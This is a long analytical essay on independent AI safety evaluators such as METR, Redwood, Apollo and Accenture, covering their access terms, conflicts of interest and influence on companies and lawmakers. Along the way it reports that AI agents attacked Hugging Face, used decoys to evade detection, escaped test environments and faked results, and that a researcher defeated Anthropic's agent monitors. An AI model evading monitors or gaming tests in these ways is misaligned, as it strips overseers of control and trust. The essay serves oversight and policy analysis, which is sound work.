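OpenAI's terms for a pilot that summer were much tighter. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had one researcher at the company to test its monitoring of internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that never left the premises.

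The researchers wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary. The summary came out on 22 October, more than ten weeks after the pilot ended. The researchers had found several weaknesses, and OpenAI said it had fixed them, but the researchers had not verified this. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions.

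That last condition is worse for readers than an ordinary redaction right because they can't tell a censored summary from a complete one. When an evaluator can say that something is missing, readers know to be cautious and can ask the company why. METR's Hugging Face investigation overlapped with the pilot at the same company, but its terms let METR tell readers about redactions. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

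### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety and alignment: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical point of contact with METR. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said he received no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied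 sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI, by contrast, said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, called this a "significant breach of trust", and denied that it had fired anyone for raising safety concerns. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. He adds that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the matter believed the researchers.

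Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to METR can still break a rule about a particular document, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against an employee it finds troublesome. OpenAI described the breach only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth.

Whichever account is right, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking frankly to evaluators. Those employees now know that METR's main contact lost his job, and may not know why. Wang warned that people who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". In an open letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to support open discussion between those researchers and its staff. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

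### OpenAI's November agreements

Korbak and Balesni had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI still signed an agreement with METR in November, along with three other organisations. But it acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR had said that independent experiments would ideally involve access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

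The new terms are more developed than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for publication, cooling-off periods, resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. ITPro reports that assessors will receive some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs.

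OpenAI keeps a lot of control over the people involved. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that in many cases the company approves each member of the assessor's team and can choose which staff they speak to. It can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to an NPR report reproduced in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

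Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks this is a serious loss because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and can get statements from the company about things they learn informally. It also said that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

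Limited access may be enough for some of this work. Transluce can find out whether a test for deception works without reading staff conversations. Employee-like access is more useful for finding problems that nobody thought to put in the contract. OpenAI's assessors may give sound answers to the questions they agreed to study, but if they report no other problems, that is weak evidence that there are none. They also can't easily hear from a worried employee in confidence, as METR's proposed private interviews would have allowed.

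Zvi notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Falling short of that pledge would be less serious if the pilots led to broader access, as OpenAI says it expects.

### How much should companies hold back?

Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. A detailed account of how a monitoring system fails also shows readers how to evade it. Even fairly limited access can reveal more than a company intends, since an evaluator can sometimes work out a model's size and parts of its design from the probabilities the model assigns to words. Evaluators who visit several companies may also unintentionally carry ideas from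 one to another.

Attackers also target small evaluators. In August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later they systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. Still, a company would have good reason to ask about the incidents before sending METR an unreleased model or a description of its defences.

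These risks call for different precautions. To guard against theft, it may be safest for evaluators to work on the company's premises. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company can share sensitive systems more securely there, because it can supervise the work and control what leaves the building. It can also vet evaluators and require them to wait before working for a rival. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

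Physical controls do less to protect what an evaluator remembers, and they can't protect anything published in a report. Excluding model architecture is therefore a more defensible precaution than stopping evaluators from talking to staff or from telling readers that something is missing. Delaying publication is also sensible if the evaluator has found a security hole that the company needs to fix. A delay is harder to justify if the evaluator has found that the company broke its own safety policy, because attackers can't exploit that.

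Developers may also limit access because they worry that evaluators will uncover improprieties that would damage their reputation or create legal risks, a concern Charnock and colleagues note. Someone outside the company can't easily distinguish this worry from a concern about trade secrets, because either could lead to the same redaction.

Their proposed terms would make it harder to use one as cover for the other. Evaluators would get any information they asked for unless the company gave them a specific reason for refusing. They would work inside the company continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter, stating whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to these terms on access and redactions, while OpenAI's November agreements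 are further away, especially on access to staff.

Better access increases the risk of leaks and takes up the time of the developer's engineers, who have to answer questions and supervise visitors. In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues suggested that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, because companies often volunteer for assessments that no law requires. But this shows only that companies value the limited assessments they have agreed to. A company might gain most of the reputational benefit from a narrow review and see little reason to allow a deeper one.

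Common minimum terms would strengthen evaluators' negotiating position. A company can now offer each evaluator a different deal, and an evaluator that insists on private interviews may lose the work to one that doesn't. The AI Evaluator Forum has outlined minimum conditions for credible embedded assessments, but they will help an evaluator only if its competitors insist on them too.

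## Can evaluators be independent of the companies they assess?

A company that chooses its evaluators and sets their terms can get a favourable report without asking for one. An evaluation involves dozens of judgement calls, such as which tests to run, how long to keep trying after a model fails, whether to contest a redaction, and whether to call a risk "low" or "very low". An honest evaluator who wants to stay on good terms with the company may settle each close call in the company's favour. The report can then be more favourable than the evidence supports without containing anything false.

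Evaluators can depend on companies for money and access. They may also have friends or former colleagues there, later work there themselves, or share the companies' assumptions about which risks matter. Removing one of these dependencies often leaves the others in place. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies but couldn't do most of its recent work without their cooperation.

### Money

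An evaluator that charges a fee has a reason to want the company to hire it again. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, add that an assessor may rely on a single client or hold shares in it. They cite research showing that such incentives systematically bias financial auditors' findings towards what management would like. They give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

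METR is funded by donations, apart from a small contract to advise the EU AI Office. According to its *Why donate?*, METR cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction, but it does accept free use of the companies' models. In a disclosure that NPR quoted, METR acknowledged that this free use and its work with non-public models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

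Free use of models can be worth a lot. The credits for the Hugging Face investigation, for example, were worth roughly $400,000. But METR has pledges of about $71 million and could probably pay for much of this use itself. It can't buy access to an unreleased model unless the company agrees, so needing the company's permission is probably a bigger problem for its independence than accepting free tokens.

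METR's stated rule also doesn't mention investors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A donor with a stake in Anthropic could lose money if METR published a damning report. Donors seem to have less influence than a client would, since METR has many of them and none can cut off its access to a model. Some presumably gave because they fear what AI might do, and would want to hear bad news.

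Apollo Research, by contrast, thinks that evaluators should charge for their work. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks clients to pay a fair market rate. It refuses payment that depends on the result, and it takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. These rules prevent a company from buying a particular result, but Apollo still has an interest in getting the next contract.

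### Accenture

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluation. Anthropic said it did this because the work is important and urgent, and that the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

The larger conflict comes from Accenture and Anthropic's other business together. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Accenture also advertises Cyber.AI, a cybersecurity platform the two companies launched together. A finding that Claude is hard to control would hurt products that Accenture sells to its clients. This conflict would exist even if a charity paid for the evaluation. Accenture has not yet published a finding, and nobody has shown that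 it has softened one, but Arthur Andersen also had consulting income at stake when it audited Enron. NPR noted that neither company's press release acknowledged the potential conflict.

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers and others published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is a network of twelve organisations. The signatories, who included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators with full editorial control. They said that, at a minimum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings.

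Accenture plainly fails the condition on commercial business. It also plans to evaluate other developers, and it would have the same problem at OpenAI, with which it announced a similar partnership a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). The signatories did not object to fees as such, so Apollo's would be acceptable. Some of the forum's members could compete with Accenture for this work and would gain from a rule that excluded it, but the rule is still sensible, because a company that sells Claude shouldn't be the main judge of Claude's safety.

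### Access and the Frontier Risk Report

A company can harm an evaluator more by withholding its next model than by withholding a fee. Adan and colleagues draw on the idea of structural capture, in which researchers who depend on a company's systems feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even if nobody censors them.

METR described this pressure in its own Frontier Risk Report, a study of AI agents inside four companies in early 2026. It wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected both the project's design and smaller decisions. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It mentioned them in the report only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting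 supporting details are missing without a note. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment".

The pressure was towards leniency, so METR's finding that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments is, if anything, understated. Readers have more reason to doubt the reassuring conclusion that the agents could not have made such deployments highly robust, although METR based it partly on its own tests and not only on what the companies chose to disclose.

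The omitted claims are harder to assess. Any careful editor would cut a claim that was both shaky and beside the point, but nobody can tell from the published text whether METR held unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones. Companies could also withdraw silently, so if a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked what METR was finding, the public would not know. The report is therefore fairly good evidence that the danger existed at the companies that stayed, but it can't show how common good or bad practice is across the industry.

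METR stood by its conclusions and called for clearer disclosure standards for future assessments. Its candour is a reason to trust it more, since an evaluator that published no such note might have made the same compromises. A reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was probably true in the spring. By the autumn, Anthropic had publicly promised outside scrutiny and needed a credible evaluator, which may help explain why METR got better terms.

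Refusing payment didn't give METR full control over its text. It evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could still review and edit the summary, Tom's Guide reported. METR approved the final version.

### People

The people who evaluate AI companies often used to work for them, or for the charities that fund evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI who now runs Guidelight, one of the forum's members. Hedley also used to direct the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds are among METR's donors. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser at Transluce.

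None of these moves shows that anyone's findings are wrong. But a reviewer who likes the people at the company may assume that a missing record is an oversight, when a stranger would suspect concealment. A reviewer who hopes to work there has a reason to avoid making enemies. Koivula and Tlaie also point out that evaluators may recruit from AI companies, whose former staff often have to wait before they can sell their shares.

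METR has disclosed ties of this kind. According to NPR, some staff and collaborators directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff. METR was also working out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. It has since adopted a conflict of interest policy that weighs "required skills and potential bias", and says it mitigates conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports. This approach could let someone with ties to a company stay on a project if METR needed their expertise. Apollo's published rule is stricter but narrower. It removes anyone considered to have a financial interest in a company from evaluations of it, but wouldn't exclude a close friend of the company's head of safety.

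Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. He has worked in nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government. Former employees also know where a company's weak points are likely to be, and Barnes worked at OpenAI before she became an evaluator. Excluding everyone with a connection would leave few people able to do the work.

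Job offers are easier to deal with. An evaluator could bar staff who are negotiating a job with a company from assessing it, and could require a waiting period before they join it. Good pay also helps, and METR advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI companies, though a nonprofit can't match the equity those companies offer.

### A shared outlook

Bak-Coleman argues that many of the forum's members belong to a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Much of this money funded work on AI safety and threats to human survival. Bak-Coleman has strong views of his own, and calls the claim that AI is poised to destroy humanity "crank". But his criticism doesn't depend on who is right about extinction. If most evaluators worry about the same dangers, they may leave others unstudied, or read too much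 into ambiguous behaviour that fits their fears.

An evaluator's outlook pushes it towards alarm, while its dependence on the company for access pushes it towards leniency. The two need not cancel out, because they affect different parts of the work. Outlook influences which risks the evaluator studies and how it interprets a strange transcript. The need for access has more effect on how bluntly it describes the company. An evaluator could therefore exaggerate what a model might do while being too lenient about how the developer supervises it.

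A shared outlook can also make an evaluator too comfortable with a company's safety staff. If both learned the subject from the same people, they may both find an argument convincing when someone from aviation or nuclear safety would ask for evidence that neither had thought to collect. Evaluators aren't always very separate from each other, either. METR's staff list includes Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation as a researcher at Redwood.

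METR's record doesn't suggest that its outlook determines its results. METR reported that it knew of no real case of an agent making an egregious grab for long-term power, which an organisation determined to frighten people would have played down. It is harder to show that METR has asked the right questions, because readers can't tell from its published work which studies it never thought of doing.

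### The AEF-1 standard

The forum published AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, and METR contributed to the standard, so evaluators helped write the rules readers may use to judge them.

According to Adan and colleagues, an independent evaluator needs enough technical access to at least send a model open-ended queries, and ideally to examine its internals. It also needs enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. It should control the scope of the evaluation, the methods and how the results are presented. Evaluators who adopt AEF-1 answer a list of questions about these conditions and about conflicts of interest.

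SecureBio's disclosure about its assessment of OpenAI's Astra model shows how little time an evaluator may get. The AEF-1 standard suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit. It ended up with four, as NPR reported. The standard didn't get SecureBio more time, but readers can use it to judge how rushed the work was.

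How well METR meets these conditions varies by project. Its study of research acceleration at Anthropic did well on time and access, though redactions limited what METR could present. Its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol fell short on control because METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish the post. The companies meet METR's need for computing power by giving it free tokens, which they can withdraw.

Apollo's record on these conditions varies just as much. It had far less time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than the forum's guideline recommends, but its four months at OpenAI are well above the guideline. However, OpenAI is limiting Apollo's access to information and interviews, so Apollo won't fully control the scope of its work there. Whether an evaluator meets these conditions depends more on the terms of each contract than on whether it charges a fee.

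The conflict of interest questions are the weaker part of AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that they omit recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and don't adequately cover family and friends. Evaluators must disclose whether a competitor of the company they assess owns part of them, but AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Donors' stakes in AI companies can also go undisclosed.

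That last gap matters most for METR, given the criticism of its ties to Anthropic's investors. Ownership is a more obvious question for Apollo, which has its own investors. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 can't stop companies from using future access as leverage. This applies to both evaluators, and better disclosure forms won't fix that problem. The forum could close most of the other gaps by adding questions.

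### What would make evaluators less dependent?

Any evaluator will depend on somebody. A government institute needs ministers to fund it, and an evaluator funded by a foundation could lose that money if the foundation's priorities change. METR receives some public money from Britain's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. It is therefore most useful to ask whether someone with different dependencies could check an evaluator's findings.

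Pooled funding would stop a company from punishing its evaluator by cancelling the contract. Koivula and Tlaie cite TÜV, the German system of safety inspection, as a precedent. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. No single owner was the inspectors' only client, and the association stood to lose money if a boiler it insured exploded. An AI fund could copy the pooling fairly easily, but without the insurance it would lack the financial incentive to catch faults. Someone other than the developers would also have to choose the evaluators, or the companies could jointly favour lenient ones.

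Public money would make evaluators less dependent on the industry, but governments have interests in it too. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) described President Trump as unwilling to impede the growth of an industry that is driving the economy. That might influence what an American agency funds. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reported that Anthropic proposed pooled or state funding in its Advanced AI Framework in June. Neither would give evaluators a right to see anything, however. Kokotajlo, who sits on Apollo's board, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

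Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and the easiest to adopt now. It works well for facts such as how many days an evaluator had for testing, because readers can draw their own conclusions. It works less well for friendships, because a reader who learns that an evaluator's staff are close to people at the company still doesn't know how far to discount the report, and may discount an honest one too heavily.

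According to Failure First, a website on AI safety, a 2013 European Union regulation introduced rotation for credit rating agencies, which depended on fees from the firms whose securities they rated. An evaluator due to leave anyway has less to lose from a harsh report. But newcomers to an AI company make mistakes, as METR and Redwood did at first with the Hugging Face evidence. There are so few evaluators to rotate that moving individual staff between companies may be more practical than replacing the whole organisation, as long as the staff keep each company's secrets.

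Using several evaluators avoids much of that loss. The signatories of the open letter want companies to embed more than one and let them say publicly where their conclusions differ. Anthropic also expects developers to work with several, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. But a company could give more work to whichever evaluator is most lenient. Readers would notice the leniency only if another team had studied the same question, preferably one with different funders and a different background. So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly given each evaluator a different job.

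## How do findings reach companies and policymakers, and do they change decisions?

METR and its peers can't stop a release or order a company to change its practices. Their findings matter only if someone with that power, usually a company executive, a regulator or a legislator, acts on them.

It is easy to overestimate how often evaluators' findings change decisions. Companies and legislatures now make decisions about AI safety almost every week, so many will follow a METR report by chance. Timing alone is therefore weak evidence of influence. The evidence is much stronger if the people who made the decision cite the report or say that it changed their minds.

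### Routes to companies

Findings reach a company fastest through a private report. In March 2026, a researcher tested Anthropic's agent monitoring by acting in place of an AI model. METR told its donors that the researcher had disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which roughly correspond to a model's written reasoning. METR therefore thought that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat. Anthropic's engineers could use the details at once, while publishing all of them might have helped an attacker. But a company can ignore a private report without anyone outside knowing.

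Developers also report outside evaluators' results in system cards, as OpenAI did in February 2025 with METR's evaluation of GPT-4.5. The developer writes the card and publishes it with the model, so outsiders read the results too late to object to the release.

A company has less control over a review that METR publishes itself. In May 2026, METR wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported one of its conclusions about risk, and Anthropic's customers, staff and critics could all read the review.

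METR also advises companies before there is a model to evaluate. In autumn 2025 it was still helping them write their safety policies, according to its progress report for that period. Its staff contributed to STREAM, a standard for what companies should disclose to show that their tests for chemical and biological dangers are rigorous.

### Routes to governments

METR's conversations with government institutes mostly leave no public record, but government use of its tools is easier to trace. In October 2025 it released MALT, a collection of examples of AI agents behaving in ways that threaten the integrity of a test. METR reported that by the end of November, Britain's AI Security Institute had used MALT to test how reliably different monitors detect such behaviour. At least one government unit also uses Hawk, METR's software for running evaluations on a large scale. Neither example shows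 that METR's work changed a government's decision.

Governments also ask for comments before they settle a policy. METR answered five such requests from US agencies between June 2023 and March 2025. The last concerned the AI Action Plan that the White House was preparing. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) described the time-horizon trend four days before METR published its paper on it. METR told officials that the length of tasks AI could handle had grown more than a hundredfold in five years, and that the trend implied month-long tasks within another five.

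METR recommended four priorities for the government. It should help companies secure their models against theft, and its standards agency, NIST, should take the lead in writing standards for when and how to measure dangerous capabilities. The government should also prepare to require reporting and outside oversight of the largest AI projects, in case these become necessary, and measure how far the leading developers have automated their own research.

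Anyone could respond to the request, so even a close match between METR's advice and later federal policy would be poor evidence that METR caused the policy. The outcome of the last recommendation is more informative. A year and a half later, METR was doing the recommended measurement itself, at one company and with that company's permission.

The European AI Office pays METR, under a technical assistance contract, to support its methods for assessing loss-of-control risks. In May 2025 the European Commission invited bids for €9 million of similar work, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). One of the six lots was on loss of control, and METR's contract may have come from it. The Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender requires contractors to run workshops with the AI Office that produce a model of each risk and thresholds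 for it, and to build new evaluation tools that only the Commission can use. The research group that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons will also assess frontier models for the office, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.

A contractor in this position could have more influence than a widely read paper, because the thresholds may later affect when the regulator steps in. But outsiders would have difficulty seeing that influence, since the tools are private.

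Testimony is much more visible. METR's president, Chris Painter, who leads its dealings with governments and AI companies, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he said that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what people had observed AI systems do. He told the senators that the Hugging Face attack was "just an offshoot" of the agents' more ambitious effort to cheat (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He also asked companies and the government to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work, and when agents misbehave (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

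### Tying safeguards to measured capabilities

METR's most widely adopted idea is that companies should strengthen their safeguards as their models become more capable. A company names a dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. It decides what test result would show that a model had this ability, and commits to having certain safeguards ready before a model develops it. One possible test compares how well people carry out steps of the dangerous task with the model and with only ordinary tools such as a search engine. METR wrote in its 2025 response that expecting these safeguards of every AI system would be inappropriate, because they can be costly and many systems are plainly not dangerous.

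METR, then called ARC Evals, described the basic components of "responsible scaling policies" in September 2023. By February 2025, METR's list of published safety policies covered eight companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

METR says it prototyped the approach and that many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea. Safety staff at the companies might have arrived at something similar on their own. But METR also advised many of the leading developers on their policies, so it probably helped the idea spread faster and shaped some of the details. Nobody can say how many companies would have written such a policy without METR.

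Getting companies to keep the commitments was harder. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

METR had pointed to this weakness a year earlier in its response to the White House, warning that AI developers could not ensure on their own that everyone created and followed common standards. It quoted a policy in which one developer said that adopting its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. A company that expects its rivals to continue anyway has little reason to stop, even if it agrees with METR about the danger.

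Anthropic's new policy relies heavily on risk reports, which METR now reviews. The company has therefore partly replaced a firm commitment with a written argument that outsiders can criticise. This gave METR more to do, but Anthropic doesn't have to do anything if METR's verdict is bad.

### What Anthropic did after the May 2026 review

METR criticized the first of these risk reports most harshly. Among other objections, it said that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey and had neglected the danger that AI could speed up research without fully automating it.

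Anthropic's next report, in August, did discuss how much AI was speeding up its research, and the company let METR see the private version and a lot of other internal data.

Anthropic may well have made these changes in response to the review's criticism, but the dates show only that they came after it. Anthropic had other reasons to make them, because its models had become much stronger since February and the summer's incidents had made outside scrutiny more valuable to it. It also kept using staff surveys, and METR still found the answers hard to interpret. The review came too late to affect the release of Claude Opus 4.6, which had already been public for about three months.

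The evidence is better for some smaller changes. In 2025, after METR asked for details, Anthropic corrected a claim about how it had trained its models. That year METR also recommended changes to the experiments OpenAI was using to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make its gpt-oss models, and OpenAI followed up on the recommendations. In 2026 OpenAI said it had fixed weaknesses that METR and Redwood had found in its monitoring, although neither group had verified the fixes. These changes followed narrow, specific findings and required fairly little of the companies. Neither company said in any of these cases that it had delayed a release because of METR.

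Anthropic could make its reaction to reviews much easier to judge by publicly answering each criticism, as scientists answer referees' comments on their papers. Readers could then see which changes it made because of METR, and which criticisms it considered and rejected.

### What lawmakers did after the Hugging Face report

METR's report on the Hugging Face attack can't have caused the following moves by lawmakers, which all came before its publication on 26 August 2026. OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on 21 July. Within days, two members of the House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario". A bipartisan group of six House members proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. Before OpenAI's disclosure,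 Senator Mark Warner had already called for the National Security Agency to test such models, according to Henrys in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*. The week after the disclosure, Senator Maria Cantwell used a hearing to explore the need for strong federal testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

The report's influence is clearest in a letter that Senator Richard Blumenthal sent to Sam Altman on 9 September. Blumenthal (2026) cited the report when he described the agents' attempts to avoid detection, including a plan for some to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys. He asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood any information they requested, why it had given them data from only a limited period, and whether they had unrestricted access to the logs for the whole operation.

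The letter shows that a senator used METR's findings, but not that they changed his position. He argued that the incident showed the need for mandatory independent audits, which his own bill would already require. He had learned about the limits on METR's access from The New York Times, so some of the information reached him through the press.

Other actions followed METR's report without a clear link to it. On 4 September, three state legislators from California, New York and Illinois called for an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry that month and sent Altman 16 questions. His inquiry followed OpenAI's internal investigation, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI announced changes to its testing and monitoring around the time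 of the reports, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. METR's investigation had not covered the company's planned fixes, so those changes more likely came from OpenAI's own inquiry.

Hawley also chaired the September hearing at which Painter testified. Liu reports that Altman declined to appear. Krishnan writes that several lawmakers backed Painter's call for more public reporting of incidents, though some may already have held that view. Hawley was more interested in making developers pay for the harm their agents cause. Two other senators, Gary Peters and Joni Ernst, worried that China would not slow down if the United States did. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

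People outside Congress have used the investigation to argue for stronger ones. Two experts, Arnold and Llerena, noted that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and work with specialists such as METR, according to Common Dreams. If Congress created such a body and members of Congress cited the limits of METR's investigation as a reason, that would be much better evidence of influence than a mention in a hearing.

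### Do evaluations help companies more than they restrain them?

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction think outside evaluations do more harm than good. They argue that an evaluation can restrain a company only if a bad result has consequences, and at present it usually has none. The company can invite METR in, fix a few faults, mention METR in the system card and release the model on schedule. The public may then believe that someone is supervising the company. The company also gets expert advice paid for by METR's donors, from people who could have been campaigning for binding rules instead.

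These critics also think that evaluations put the burden of proof on the wrong side. In their view, if experts disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone, the developer should have to show that it is safe before going further. By looking for dangerous abilities one model at a time, evaluators seem to accept that companies may continue until someone finds such an ability.

Critics also object to measures of general capability, such as the time horizon, because investors can use them as a reason to put more money into AI and companies can treat them as targets to beat. Governments can use the same measures to prepare for more capable AI, but investors and companies may well act first.

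The complaint about consequences fits what has happened so far. METR's documented effects on companies are corrections and repairs that a developer with a reasonable safety team would make willingly. Its most ambitious attempt to bind companies in advance, through their safety policies, failed at Anthropic when the commitment looked likely to become burdensome.

Defenders of evaluation reply that binding rules need people who know how to test for the dangers. Legislators can more easily require outside assessment if working methods already exist, and the European AI Office is now paying for help with them. Illinois has passed a law that requires outside audits. In its 2025 response, METR urged the US government to prepare to require outside oversight of the largest projects. This weakens the claim that evaluators offer themselves as a substitute for regulation, though it doesn't show that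 evaluation is the best use of donors' money.

Critics who want companies to bear the burden of proof have a stronger objection to tests than to METR's newer reviews. In those reviews, Anthropic has to argue that its models are safe enough, and METR can reject the argument without showing that any model is dangerous. METR did reject Anthropic's argument in May 2026, but no rule required the company to act in response.

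Whether METR makes companies look safer than they are is harder to judge. Its Frontier Risk Report was not good publicity for the four companies involved, and Blumenthal used METR's incident report against OpenAI. But in all five of its reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR agreed that the risk was low or very low, even when it found the supporting argument inadequate. A company can easily quote that agreement and leave out the criticism.

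### Is measurement still enough?

A related claim is that measurement was more useful when few people believed AI was advancing quickly. Now that agents have broken into a real company, lawmakers arguably need proposals more than further measurements. Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* argues for rules based on what an agent has permission to do, such as running code, spending money or logging in to other systems. Regulators can observe these permissions directly, whereas developers could spend years disputing which benchmark score should trigger a rule.

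METR's difficulty measuring the strongest models supports this argument. Its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon changed more than twentyfold depending on how it counted cheating, so a legal threshold based on that estimate would be almost useless.

METR has moved some of its effort away from measuring capability. It now says the world needs both early warnings and ways to verify what developers are doing to reduce risk. It has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

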